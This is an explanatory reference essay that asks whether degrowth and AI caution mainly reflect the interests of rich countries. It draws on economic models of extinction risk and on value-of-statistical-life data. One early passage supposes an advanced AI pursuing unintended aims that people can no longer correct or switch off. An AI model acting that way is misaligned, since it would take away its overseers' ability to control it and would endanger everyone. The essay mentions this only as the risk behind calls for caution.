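# Whether degrowth and caution about AI reflect the priorities of affluent countries

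## What is claimed, and about which positions

In September 2026 Nigeria's government told the United Nations General Assembly that it refused to surrender the country's technological future to "paranoia" about artificial intelligence (AI), according to Premium Times' *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)* (2026). In the same week Kenya's president, William Ruto, was among the signatories of the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which calls for mandatory testing of the most capable AI systems before release.

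Critics apply an older argument, that rich societies can afford caution and poor ones cannot, to both degrowth and AI caution. They claim that both are mainly positions of rich societies, because wealth makes them affordable. Degrowth is a planned reduction of production and consumption in rich countries, meant to cut environmental damage while keeping or raising well-being. AI caution is support for slowing, halting or placing conditions on the development of the most capable AI because it might cause a catastrophe. The two positions have different supporters and involve different sacrifices, so evidence about one does not carry over to the other.

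### Degrowth

Degrowth got its name in France. In *A response to the Financial Times*, Timothée Parrique, an economist at the University of Lausanne, dates the word *décroissance* to the early 2000s and traces the thinking behind it to critics of growth in the 1970s. In Scroll, the economists Claudius Gräbner-Radkowitsch and Birte Strunk name the philosopher André Gorz and the economist Serge Latouche among the early proponents.

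Definitions of degrowth vary widely. Parrique (2025), in *Defining degrowth*, compared 115 of them in English and French and identified five elements: total production and consumption shrink, the purpose is a smaller ecological footprint, citizens plan the reduction democratically, they share its burdens fairly, and well-being stays secure. Some industries would expand, but others would contract by more. The shrinking would stop once the economy fit within ecological limits, and output would then stay roughly level.

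An ecological footprint is the area of productive land and water that a population needs to supply its resources and absorb its waste. Parrique puts the French footprint at 4.5 global hectares (hectares of average productivity) per person, while the country's own ecosystems can provide 2.4. On those figures, France would have to cut its footprint by nearly half to stay within that limit.

Parrique says degrowth would reduce gross domestic product (GDP), because GDP measures output and output would be smaller. In *Why and how we should question growth*, published in Development and Cooperation, the development researcher Daniele Malerba treats degrowth as a decline in the flow of materials and not explicitly in GDP. Both insist that degrowth differs from a recession, which nobody plans and which has no social or ecological aim. Parrique's version is more useful for examining the affluence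 claim, because he is plain about what people would give up.

Supporters of green growth share the environmental goal but expect cleaner technology to achieve it while the economy grows. The factual dispute is over decoupling, which means that output rises while environmental damage falls. The Financial Times video that Parrique answers cites the Breakthrough Institute, an American think tank, which counted 32 countries that have cut carbon emissions while growing since 2005. Parrique replies that carbon is only one of several pressures on ecosystems and that a few countries' success in cutting emissions may not extend to the rest.

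A third camp is neutral about growth. As Malerba describes this "a-growth" position, it rejects GDP as a measure of prosperity, and a government would adopt the environmental and social policies it thinks right whether GDP then rose or fell. Supporters of a-growth, degrowth and green growth might therefore all vote for the same carbon tax, so a poll that finds majorities for protecting the environment "even at some cost to growth" does not show majority support for degrowth.

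Most degrowth advocates exempt poor countries. Parrique compares asking them to shrink their economies with asking someone short of food to go on a diet, and notes that the richest tenth of humanity produces 48 percent of emissions while the poorer half produces 12 percent. He adds that emissions are easier to cut in affluent countries "that can afford the slowdown". Advocates thus rely on affordability themselves to decide which countries should go first, while critics use it to explain why anyone supports degrowth.

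Some people within the movement oppose the exemption. In *Degrowth, global asymmetries, and ecosocial justice*, Lang (2024), a German scholar who works in Ecuador, agrees that degrowth is mainly presented as a perspective from and for the countries of the North, but argues that the pursuit of growth harms poorer societies as well. Latin America's growth after 2000 came largely from exporting raw materials. It reduced poverty for a time, but poverty rose again when commodity prices fell after 2014, while the fortunes of the very rich had grown several times faster than the economy. Lang also recalls that in 2022 Irene Vélez, then Colombia's mining and energy minister, said that developed countries should be asked to degrow. Colombian business and political leaders attacked the remark.

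### AI existential risk and AI caution

AI existential risk is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or permanently and drastically reduces humanity's prospects. This could happen if a system pursued aims its developers did not intend and people could no longer correct it or switch it off. It could also happen if a person or state used a very capable system to build weapons or seize power. People who take the risk seriously rarely think the outcome is certain. They usually argue that even a modest probability of so large a loss justifies considerable sacrifices to reduce it.

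The policies that follow from caution about AI vary widely in strictness. Mandatory testing would require developers to let qualified evaluators examine a model before release, which may delay a model that passes by only weeks. Pacing goes further by limiting how quickly developers may move from one generation of models to the next, for instance through a required wait or a cap on computing power. A halt would stop the training of more capable models, either until researchers meet a safety standard or indefinitely. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, to back international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. By September, industry leaders were also asking for a slowdown, according to CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

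These policies concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They still allow diffusion, the spread and everyday use of existing AI. Even under a complete halt, a clinic could keep using last year's model. AI caution is also narrower than worry about AI. Someone who fears for their job or dislikes fake videos may have no opinion on whether to delay the next model. A person can also accept the existential risk but oppose a slowdown, for example because less careful developers might take the lead.

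The two positions differ most in who would bear the burden. Under degrowth, only rich countries are meant to give something up, although Malerba warns that poorer countries could lose export sales when rich customers buy less. Slowing AI would delay its benefits for everyone. If a more capable model would have found a malaria vaccine, a three-year pause would postpone that vaccine in Kenya as well as in Norway, even if poor countries were exempt. If the risk from AI is real, the pause would also protect people in all countries.

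### Which countries count as rich

The World Bank sorts countries into four groups by gross national income (GNI) per person, which is the total income of a country's residents, including income from abroad, divided by its population. Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026) gives the thresholds that apply through June 2027. The examples come from *World Bank Economy Classification by Country* (2026) for the two lower groups and from the World Bank's own country list for the two upper ones.

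| Income group | GNI per person in 2025 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $1,175 or less | Ethiopia |
| Lower-middle | $1,176 to $4,635 | Kenya |
| Upper-middle | $4,636 to $14,375 | Brazil |
| High | More than $14,375 | Norway |

"Lower-income countries" here means the low-income and lower-middle-income groups, and "rich countries" means the high-income group. Neither term covers the upper-middle-income group, which is awkward because that group includes China, the main rival of the United States in frontier AI. Nigeria and Kenya are both lower-middle-income countries, so income group cannot explain why their governments took different positions at the UN.

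Countries also move between income groups. According to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why* (2026), Viet Nam and the Philippines entered the upper-middle group in July 2026, so polls from earlier years counted them among the lower-income countries. Those two moved up because of growth, but Togo rose from low to lower-middle mainly because a census counted 11.7 percent fewer people than previously estimated, which raised its measured income per person. A change of group is therefore weak evidence that a country's residents feel richer, and even weaker evidence that their views have changed.

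### Four statements inside the affluence claim

People who make the affluence claim tend to run together four statements that need different evidence:

- **Location:** the people who hold the position live mostly in rich countries.
- **Causation:** affluence leads people to hold it.
- **Affordability:** only rich societies can bear its cost.
- **Rejection:** poorer countries will refuse it.

The claim about where degrowth's supporters live is harder to check than it looks, because the answer depends on whom one counts. Malerba observes that most degrowth research comes from industrialised countries. That supports the claim for researchers, but universities in rich countries produce a large share of research on almost any subject, so degrowth needs to be compared with other fields. If representative polls found as much support in India as in Germany, that would count against the claim. The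 method of counting can also bias the result. Parrique's 115 definitions cover only the two languages that Parrique reads, so a count of the people who wrote them would miss anyone who writes only in Spanish or Hindi. Some advocates respond to the charge by citing degrowth's intellectual origins. Gräbner-Radkowitsch and Strunk report that the anthropologist Jason Hickel credits the Bengali poet Rabindranath Tagore and the Indian economist J. C. Kumarappa as inspirations, but this is little evidence of who supports degrowth now.

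Showing that affluence causes these views is much harder. Even if rich countries do contain more supporters of AI caution, they also contain most of the companies that build frontier AI, and people who live near an industry or work in it hear more about its dangers. Similarly, an environmentalist in a country with a large footprint has an obvious reason to ask that country to shrink its economy. Better evidence would compare richer and poorer people within one country who have similar schooling and knowledge of the subject, or follow the same people as their incomes change. The claim would gain support if higher income consistently went with more caution, and lose support if it made no difference or went with less, even if country averages pointed the other way. Inferring differences between individuals from country averages is an error called the ecological fallacy. Economic theory does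 offer a possible mechanism, since safety may be a luxury good, which people spend a growing share of their income on as they get richer. Evidence from people's behaviour would still be needed to show that this happens.

A policy's costs, and who bears them, are a separate matter from why people like it. The affordability statement would be right about degrowth if poorer countries could not withstand the loss of exports, or if even rich countries could not shrink without pushing their own poor into hardship. In the second case no country could afford degrowth, which goes further than the statement does. The statement would be wrong if aid, debt relief or fairer trade could cover the losses. For AI caution, the answer depends on what lower-income countries would gain from more capable models, how much of that gain they could get from existing ones, and what they stand to lose in a catastrophe.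 The answer is unlikely to be the same for a mandatory test as for an indefinite halt.

The claim that lower-income countries will reject these positions is a forecast about governments and publics, for which votes, treaties, domestic laws and conduct in negotiations are better evidence than speeches. A country may also reject only part of a position. Vélez wanted rich countries to degrow, which is compatible with rejecting degrowth at home. Gräbner-Radkowitsch and Strunk report interviews in which academics and activists in the South agreed with some of the ideas behind degrowth but rejected its language as Western. Acceptance may also be conditional. The signatories of the call on the President of the Republic of Finland's website want stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". The forecast would be well supported if lower-income governments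 refused even when richer ones met such conditions, but if they signed once the terms improved, their first refusal was a bargaining position.

### Why origin does not settle truth

Even if all four statements held, degrowth and AI caution could still be right. It is the genetic fallacy to conclude that a belief is false because of its origin or people's reasons for holding it. A rich country can pay for telescopes that track asteroids and a poor one may not, but who pays has no effect on an asteroid's path. Energy, materials and technology determine whether economies can grow without wrecking ecosystems, and whether people can keep control of very capable AI depends on how those systems behave.

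Where a view comes from can legitimately lower one's confidence in it in a narrower way. If comfortable people tended to worry about distant dangers whatever the evidence, the number of them who worry would be poor evidence of danger, though their arguments would still need an answer. The same suspicion applies to the optimism of someone who owns shares in an AI company, or of a government that badly needs growth before the next election.

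Origin matters more in deciding who pays and who chooses. Suppose two people agree that a measure costing each of them $100 a year would cut the chance of a catastrophe by the same small amount. That is 0.2 percent of income for someone who earns $50,000, but 10 percent for someone who earns $1,000, who may have to cut back on food or school fees. They can agree on all the facts and still disagree about the measure, and if only the richer person takes part in the decision, it will reflect what $100 means to that person. Malerba makes a related point about degrowth, that leaving poorer countries out of the debate would repeat a colonial pattern of imposing an agenda on them. The problem is greater with AI because a delay would affect everyone. Ethiopia's government could accept every factual premise of AI caution and still object that other people had decided how long Ethiopians should wait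 for AI.

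## Economic models in which safety is a luxury good

Safety is a luxury good only if its income elasticity is above one, meaning that when people's income rises by one percent, the amount they would pay for safety rises by more than one percent. In some economic models this can happen because each further purchase adds less to a person's well-being than the one before, while another year of life lets them enjoy everything they already have.

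### How the value of a year of life rises with income

Suppose that a person's well-being in a given year depends on consumption, c, which is what they spend on goods and services. Economists often write this "utility" as

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(c) = ū + ln c when γ = 1.

Death has a utility of zero, and the constant ū sets how good it is to be alive. γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When consumption doubles, the next dollar brings half as much well-being as before if γ is 1, and a quarter as much if γ is 2. If γ is above 1, well-being, u(c), never exceeds ū, however much a person consumes.

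To put a price on a year of life, divide the well-being in that year, u(c), by the well-being that one more unit of consumption would bring, u′(c). Dividing again by c gives the price in years of consumption:

v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)·c) = ū·c^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ), or ū + ln c when γ = 1.

When γ is 1 or more, v(c) rises with consumption. A richer person has a more enjoyable year to lose, and if γ is above 1, giving up one percent of income also reduces their well-being by less. Differentiating the formula gives an income elasticity of γ + 1/v(c), if people consume all their income. In the United States today, where v is about 6, the elasticity is roughly 1.2 for γ = 1 and 2.2 for γ = 2. With γ = 0.5 it would be about 0.7, and safety would not be a luxury. Finding out which figure is closest requires measuring what people at different incomes pay for safety.

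The American figure comes from *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*), in which the Stanford economist Charles Jones applied the formula to AI. Jones starts from a value of a statistical life of about $10 million, which is the money people give up for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, this comes to about $250,000 for each remaining year, or roughly six times average American consumption of $40,000 a year.

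Jones had used the same mechanism in an earlier paper, "Life and Growth" (2016), before AI was the main concern. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) summarises it. In the model, inventors can work on ordinary technology or on technology that saves lives. As a society gets richer, it moves inventors towards life-saving technology, accepting slower growth for better odds of survival. The shift is larger when the value of extra consumption falls faster. Clancy lists trends in rich countries that fit this account, including a rising share of research and spending devoted to health and a sharp rise since 1970 in the cost of complying with health, safety and environmental rules. These correlations over time do not show that wealth caused the change, because populations also aged over those decades and more conditions became treatable.

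### How much extinction risk Jones would accept

In the simplest version of Jones's AI model, a society decides how many years to run a powerful AI. Each year raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction. Jones made up the risk figures to illustrate the trade-off. If v(c) is the value of life measured in years of consumption, one more year of AI brings growth worth 0.1 and an expected loss of 1 percent of v(c), so the society should stop when v(c) reaches 10.

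How long that takes depends heavily on γ. If γ is 1, consumption has to grow 55-fold before v(c) rises from 6 to 10, so the society would run the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, consumption needs to grow by only 57 percent, which takes 4.5 years and carries a total extinction risk of 4 percent. If γ is 3, the society stops after 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2 percent.

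Doubling the annual risk to 2 percent lowers the stopping point to 5, which is below the American value of 6, so Americans should never switch the AI on, whatever γ is. Jones observes that people in the poorest countries, and low-income people in the United States, would be more willing to gamble. In this reference's own calculation with γ = 1, someone with a tenth of American consumption values a year of life at 3.7 years of consumption, which is under 5. At the same 2 percent annual risk, that person would want to run the AI for 13 years and would accept a 23 percent chance of extinction. The American and the poorer person want opposite policies even though they agree about the technology and its dangers, as the affluence claim predicts.

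Jones's second model replaces the annual danger with a one-time risk of extinction when society adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year. The table gives the largest risk worth taking in three cases: AI raises growth to 10 percent, AI makes consumption infinite immediately, and AI raises growth to 10 percent and also halves the death rate.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
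|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies little risk, because people who already live well are near the ceiling on well-being. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) similarly find that someone deciding on humanity's behalf whether to build AI that could do all human work would pay a great deal to reduce the chance of extinction, and might prefer not to build it if some risk remained. That result holds unless the utility function has no ceiling. Their agreement with Jones adds only limited support, since both results depend on the same assumption about how quickly consumption loses its value.

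The last column matters more for the affluence claim. The limit on utility from consumption does not apply to extra years of life, so health gains make large risks acceptable even at high γ. They also weaken the link between income and caution. If AI doubled everyone's lifespan and left consumption unchanged, the basic formula without discounting would justify a risk of up to 50 percent for rich and poor alike, because u(c) would cancel out. The luxury-good argument therefore applies much less to AI's medical benefits than to the other goods and services it provides.

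### One bet at two incomes

This example is this reference's own calculation, using Jones's formula. In this example, a rich person consumes 1 unit a year and a poor person 0.1. AI will either double a person's consumption for life or kill everyone immediately, while without AI consumption stays at its present level. The bet on AI is worth taking if the chance of surviving multiplied by u(2c) is at least u(c), so the largest acceptable risk is 1 − u(c)/u(2c).

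With γ = 1 and ū = 6, which matches the American value of a year of life, the rich person's utility would rise from 6 to 6.69, so they would accept a risk of about 10 percent. The poor person's would rise from 3.70 to 4.39, and they would accept about 16 percent. Doubling adds 0.69 to each person's utility, but the poor person has less well-being at stake. This describes what each would choose for themselves and does not mean that a poor person's life matters less.

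The comparison assumes that AI doubles both incomes. If it raises the poor person's consumption by only 20 percent, their utility rises to 3.88 and they accept a risk of about 5 percent, half of what the rich person accepts for a doubling. For both to accept the same risk, AI would have to raise the poor person's consumption by about 53 percent. At γ = 1, the risk that poorer countries would accept therefore depends as much on what they stand to gain from AI as on how poor they are.

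A higher γ changes the results. To keep the American value at 6, ū must be 8 when γ = 1.5 and 7 when γ = 2.

| γ | Rich, consumption doubles | Poor, consumption doubles | Poor, consumption rises 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 16% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 9% | 53% | 25% |
| 2 | 8% | No meaningful answer | No meaningful answer |

With γ at 1.5, the poor person accepts a far greater risk than the rich person for a doubling, and still accepts a greater risk for a 20 percent gain. But the formula already gives odd answers at this value of γ, so the result supports the affluence claim less strongly than it seems to. The formula values a year of the poor person's life at about half a year of their consumption. Jones cites an argument by the economist Sherwin Rosen that the value should be at least one full year, since anyone would give up their consumption to keep the life in which they consume it.

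At γ = 2 the formula implies that many poor people would be better off dead. Utility is 7 − 1/c, which is negative below one seventh of rich consumption, or about $5,700 a year if rich consumption is $40,000. The World Bank's lower-middle-income group ends at an income of $4,635 per person, so even allowing for lower prices, a large part of humanity would fall below that threshold. Yet people who live on far less than $5,700 work hard to keep themselves and their children alive. The error comes from fitting a curve to one rich country and extending it to incomes where nobody checked the fit, so a high γ may describe how Americans trade money against risk without being reliable for Ethiopians.

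### Why faster growth could lower total risk

Jones's models compare a dangerous technology with a safe alternative. The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner drop the assumption that halting progress is safe, since nuclear weapons and engineered viruses would remain dangerous. At a constant 0.1 percent annual risk of collapse, a civilisation has a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 1 percent chance of lasting 5,000.

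*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, December 2025 version) concludes that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is usually above zero and may be high, because faster progress brings protective technologies sooner and makes societies rich enough to want more safety.

The earlier version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), works through the second reason in detail. The level of technology, A, sets the most that people could consume. They consume a share x of this maximum and give up the rest for safety, for instance by banning a risky process or paying for pandemic detection. The annual risk of catastrophe is proportional to A^α·x^β, with β greater than α. New technology raises the risk if x stays the same, but a society could lower its risk by holding consumption constant and using all the gains for safety.

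An imagined planner then chooses x each year. While people are poor, the planner sets x at 1 and lets risk rise, because extra consumption is worth a lot to them and the future holds less to protect. Past a certain level of wealth, the planner gives up more and more potential consumption, and risk falls. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, best known from the claim that pollution first rises and then falls as countries develop. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that risk falls fast enough to leave some chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1.

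If this model is right, faster growth means humanity spends fewer years at each dangerous stage and reaches the safer stages earlier. In a simulation of the model with γ set to 1.5, the annual risk is now about 0.1 percent and peaks around 25 years from now. The chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65 percent, and jumping ten years ahead on the growth path raises it by only 0.7 percentage points.

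The result has little bearing on slowing AI in particular, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner accelerate all technologies together. They acknowledge that encouraging vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering viruses may well reduce risk more than speeding up or slowing down everything. AI caution is similarly selective, since a halt on larger models would let vaccine and AI safety research continue. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, likewise notes that their model treats technology as one-dimensional. Gan studies how an AI developer should divide its computing power and finds that the ratio of safety research to customer services should usually be highest early on. Knowledge gained early protects against every later danger, so in that setting a society that waits until it is rich to invest in safety starts too late.

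The effect of faster growth on risk also depends on whether danger comes from having a technology or from inventing it. If each new invention carries its own risk, arriving at the same inventions sooner leaves total risk unchanged, and never reaching the most dangerous ones would lower it. If running several experiments at once is more dangerous than running them in sequence, faster growth raises risk. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, quotes the December 2025 text on this point but concludes that speed is the only way to reduce exposure, even though the quoted passage allows that growth can be too fast.

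Critics have also questioned whether wealth would lead to safety. *Summary: High risk, low reward* recounts the philosopher David Thorstad's objection that Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of the model tied risk to consumption, although the worst risks probably come from technology. The later model answers much of this objection by making risk depend directly on technology. Carl Shulman's objection, in an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, is harder to answer. He argues that fear of falling behind a rival can drive spending on dangerous technology however rich people become. The planner in the model has no rivals, so the model does not capture competition like that between the United States and China.

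In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, becoming more cautious with wealth is a sensible response to having more to lose, and humanity's chance of long-term survival depends on that caution. This is awkward for the affluence claim, because critics present the link between wealth and caution as a reason to discount the caution.

### Slower growth is still growth

None of this is an argument for degrowth. Jones's 2016 paper implies that a rich society might slow its growth or redirect its research towards saving lives. On Trammell and Aschenbrenner's best path, consumption rises for ever. In their simulation, consumption growth eventually slows from 2 percent a year to 0.8 percent, and the difference goes into safety. They use the word "degrowth" only for an extreme case in which no policy could reduce risk unless consumption fell to zero.

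The utility formula could justify an actual cut in consumption if the cut removed enough danger. With γ = 1, a rich person should give up a fifth of their consumption for life if that removed an immediate extinction risk of at least 3.7 percent. For the poor person in the earlier example, the threshold is 6 percent, because the same proportional sacrifice takes away a larger share of their well-being. This fits the exemption that most degrowth advocates make for poor countries.

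But the case for degrowth rests mainly on damage to ecosystems, and the formula makes well-being depend only on consumption. Parrique's definition of degrowth requires well-being to stay secure while production shrinks, which is impossible under these models' assumptions. If people can live as well with less, as he argues, rich countries would give up much less than the formula implies. If they can't, the luxury-good mechanism could explain why rich people will pay more for a clean environment, but not why some of them prefer a smaller economy to green growth.

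### People with less time to wait

People might disagree about slowing AI for reasons other than income. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares the risk with that of surgery for a fatal illness and asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, life expectancy would be around 1,400 years. Launching it would then increase expected lifespan as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97 percent (1 − 40/1,400). If medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent. These are break-even points for life expectancy and do not show that such risks are acceptable.

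Under the same formula, the highest acceptable risk depends on how many years a person has left. If successful AI would add 20 years to anyone's life, someone with 10 years left could accept a risk of up to 67 percent, and someone with 60 years left only 25 percent. Delay also affects people unequally. During a three-year pause, a person whose risk of death is 10 percent a year has a 27 percent chance of dying, compared with 0.3 percent for someone whose risk is 0.1 percent a year.

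Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill or poor should, other things equal, prefer an earlier launch. The poor have more to gain from a better standard of living, and they tend to have fewer years left. Life expectancy at birth in the richest countries can exceed that in the poorest by more than 25 years. But the average resident of a poor country is also younger, which Bostrom reports narrows the gap in remaining years considerably without closing it. Anyone who gives extra weight to the interests of the worst-off would therefore want superintelligence sooner than someone who weights everybody equally.

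People who want advanced AI sooner can still favor some caution. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it fully, because researchers learn fastest about safety once they have the actual system to study. Safety tests improve the expected outcome in the model because a developer can launch early after good results and wait after bad ones. Even a dying patient would lose much less from a short test before release than from an indefinite halt.

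Age and health also vary within both rich and poor countries. An 80-year-old in Norway has less time to wait than a healthy 20-year-old in Kenya, so if personal survival drove opinion, the old and ill in every country would be impatient. Beliefs about the danger of AI can outweigh age, health and national income. Olle Häggström writes in *full speed ahead* that, at 58, he worries about dying in an AI catastrophe before 65, and he finds Bostrom's case for moving quickly abhorrent.

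The larger difficulty is that life-extending medicine helps poor patients only if it reaches them while they are alive. If it reached Ethiopia decades after Norway, many of the Ethiopians with the fewest years left would bear the risk without benefiting. Bostrom notes that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but he sets that question aside in the paper.

### Future people, control and imposed risk

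Bostrom's calculations count only people who already exist, though in an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he says he would not endorse this view all things considered. Extinction would prevent every later generation from living, and giving those generations more weight usually makes the models more cautious. In Jones's model with infinite consumption and γ = 2, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. If AI also halves the death rate, however, discounting less raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because future people would live longer too. Neither result depends on whether rich people care more about later generations than poor people do, and nothing in the models suggests that they do.

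Jones also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, although many people think extinction is far worse. The model does not include work that makes AI safer. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while such work reduces the risk, which is the main argument for a pause.

All of these models also assume a single planner who shares out the gains and has no interests of their own. In practice, a handful of companies in two countries build frontier AI. Whoever controls it could keep most of the benefits or use it to dominate others, so a government that expects to lose out has a reason for caution unrelated to affluence.

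The decision-makers would also be risking other people's lives. In the worked example with γ = 1, the rich person accepts a 10 percent chance of extinction to double their income, while the poor person, who would gain only 20 percent, accepts about 5 percent. If the true risk were 7 percent, the rich country would go ahead and expose the poor country's residents to a risk they had good reason to refuse.

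## What people at different incomes pay for safety

Whether safety is a luxury good in Jones's formula depends on the parameter values, so answering the question requires data on what people pay for safety. Economists have plenty of such data, most of it from rich countries.

### How economists price a small risk

Suppose two jobs are alike except that one kills an extra 1 in 10,000 workers each year and pays $960 more. For a worker who is only just willing to take the dangerous job, the value of a statistical life (VSL) is $960 ÷ 0.0001, or $9.6 million. If 10,000 people take the job, they collect $9.6 million between them and one of them will probably die, but none of them has agreed to die for that sum. Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019) stress in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* that the VSL is not what a person or a government would pay to prevent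 a certain death.

Wage studies are based on real choices, but dangerous jobs may also pay more because they are dirty or cause injuries, and separating these effects requires detailed records of deaths in each job. Other researchers study purchases and journeys, such as how much extra drivers spend on safer cars. Others ask people what they would pay for safety.

Surveys can reach any population, but tiny probabilities confuse people. Someone who would pay $50 to remove a risk of 1 in 10,000 should pay nearly $100 to remove one twice as large. If they offer $50 both times, their VSL is $500,000 on the first question and $250,000 on the second. Robinson and her co-authors reviewed 18 surveys from low- and middle-income countries. Only ten checked for this problem. In six of the ten, people offered significantly more for the larger reduction, though the increase was often less than proportional.

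### Above or below the luxury threshold

*Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) pooled 953 estimates from 68 wage studies in 14 countries. Within the United States, the income elasticity of what people will pay for safety was between 0.5 and 0.7, which means that doubling someone's income raises what they will pay by only 40 to 60 percent. In the other countries, the elasticity was just above one. *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Masterman and Viscusi, 2018) used surveys and also found a lower elasticity among richer countries.

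A larger and newer analysis, *Potential VSL adjustment factors*, draws on 276 studies from 49 countries. It is part of an October 2025 report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries.

| Comparison | Income elasticity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Within the United States, wages | 0.5 to 0.7 | Viscusi and Masterman |
| Other countries, wages | About 1.1 | Viscusi and Masterman |
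| More affluent countries, surveys | About 0.55 | Masterman and Viscusi |
| Lower-income countries, surveys | About 1.0 | Masterman and Viscusi |
| United States against low- and middle-income countries | 1.1 to 2.6, average 1.5 | Robinson and colleagues |
| All 49 countries, main models | 1.0 to 1.1 | OECD |
| Low- and middle-income groups only | 1.16 to 2.14 | OECD |

The average of 1.5 depends partly on which results were excluded. Robinson and her co-authors found 26 usable studies and set aside 12 results that looked implausible, including any in which people in a poorer country valued safety more highly, relative to income, than Americans do. That rule makes an elasticity below one impossible. They also dropped very low valuations, which would have raised the average elasticity, so the screening narrowed the range at both ends. The OECD's main estimate is less exposed to such choices,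 but its margin of error runs from about 0.7 to 1.55, so the elasticity could be above or below one.

Most of this evidence suggests that safety is not a luxury good among Americans. In comparisons between rich and poor countries, its income elasticity is close to 1, the threshold for a luxury good, and perhaps somewhat above it. The American figure fits poorly with Jones's more cautious scenarios, which imply an elasticity of 1.2 or more at American incomes.

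If the elasticity were exactly one, a Kenyan and an American would give up the same percentage of income for the same cut in risk. They would agree about a safety measure that cost everyone 2 percent of income but disagree about one that cost everyone $500. The affluence claim would therefore depend on how a policy spreads its costs, not on any difference in how much people care about staying alive.

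Comparisons between countries cannot show that income causes the difference, and the OECD notes that nobody has data that follow a representative group of people as they get richer. Repeated surveys come closest. The OECD's *Meta-analysis method and preliminary unadjusted VSL estimates* reports that when Chinese respondents were asked the same questions in 2005 and 2016, the VSL rose 25-fold, an implied elasticity of 3, though attitudes to safety may also have changed for reasons other than income. A similar pair of Czech surveys five years apart gave an elasticity of 0.77. For Taiwan, wage data from 1982 to 1997 gave between 2 and 5, but only 0.65 to 0.91 once the researchers allowed for workers choosing their own level of risk. The Taiwanese estimates depend so much on the method that they are weak support for either side.

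### Why rich-country figures stand in for poor ones

*Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (Pega, Momen and colleagues, 2026) counts 17 studies in countries that are now low-income or lower-middle-income. The studies cover 13 countries and about 22,000 people. Wage studies need reliable records of deaths at work, which many poor countries lack, and good surveys are expensive. The wage data behind Viscusi and Masterman's estimate for countries outside the United States cover only two countries that were not high-income, India and Pakistan.

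Governments and aid agencies still need a number when they decide whether a clean-air rule or a safer road is worth its cost. They usually take the American value and scale it down:

VSL in the poorer country = American VSL × (income in the poorer country ÷ American income)^elasticity

The choice of elasticity then decides almost everything. Starting from $9.6 million, Viscusi and Masterman calculate these values for an average low-income country, where income was about $620 a person:

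| Elasticity | VSL | Payment to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | $931,000 | $93 |
| 1.0 | $107,000 | $11 |
| 1.1 | $67,000 | $7 |
| 2.0 | $1,000 | 10 cents |

It isn't believable that people would spend 15 percent of a year's income on a tiny reduction in risk, as the first row implies, or that they value a life at less than two years' income, as the last row implies. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* uses an elasticity of one and advises analysts to also try 1.5 when extrapolating to low- and middle-income countries.

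Tests of the affluence claim should exclude such extrapolated figures. Published lists give a value of a statistical life (VSL) for nearly every country, including $45,000 for Burundi, but that figure doesn't come from a survey of Burundians. It is low because an economist assumed that VSL is lower where incomes are lower, so citing it as evidence that poor people value safety less would be circular.

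### Crossing the estuary in Sierra Leone

Travellers between Sierra Leone's capital, Freetown, and its international airport have to cross a wide estuary, and people have died using several of the ways across. For *Risky Transportation Choices and the Value of a Statistical Life*, León and Miguel (2016) interviewed 561 travellers in 2012 about 1,793 current and past trips. Africans and foreigners faced the same options, which avoids the usual problem of comparing different jobs in different countries.

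| Transport | Price | Time | Deaths per 100,000 passenger trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry | $2 (ordinary ticket) | 100 minutes, including a bus | 4.43 |
| Water taxi | $40 | 45 minutes | 2.55 |
| Hovercraft | $35 to $60 | 40 minutes | 3.88 |
| Helicopter | The most expensive | 12 minutes | 18.41 |

The water taxi costs $38 more than the ferry, saves 55 minutes and lowers the risk of death by 1.88 in 100,000. For someone who earns $30 an hour, the time saved is worth about $27, so safety costs the remaining $11, and choosing the water taxi implies a value of a statistical life (VSL) of at least $560,000. For someone who earns $13 an hour, the same choice implies a VSL of at least $1.4 million, because their time is worth less. The poorer traveller may therefore take the ferry even if both put the same value on their lives.

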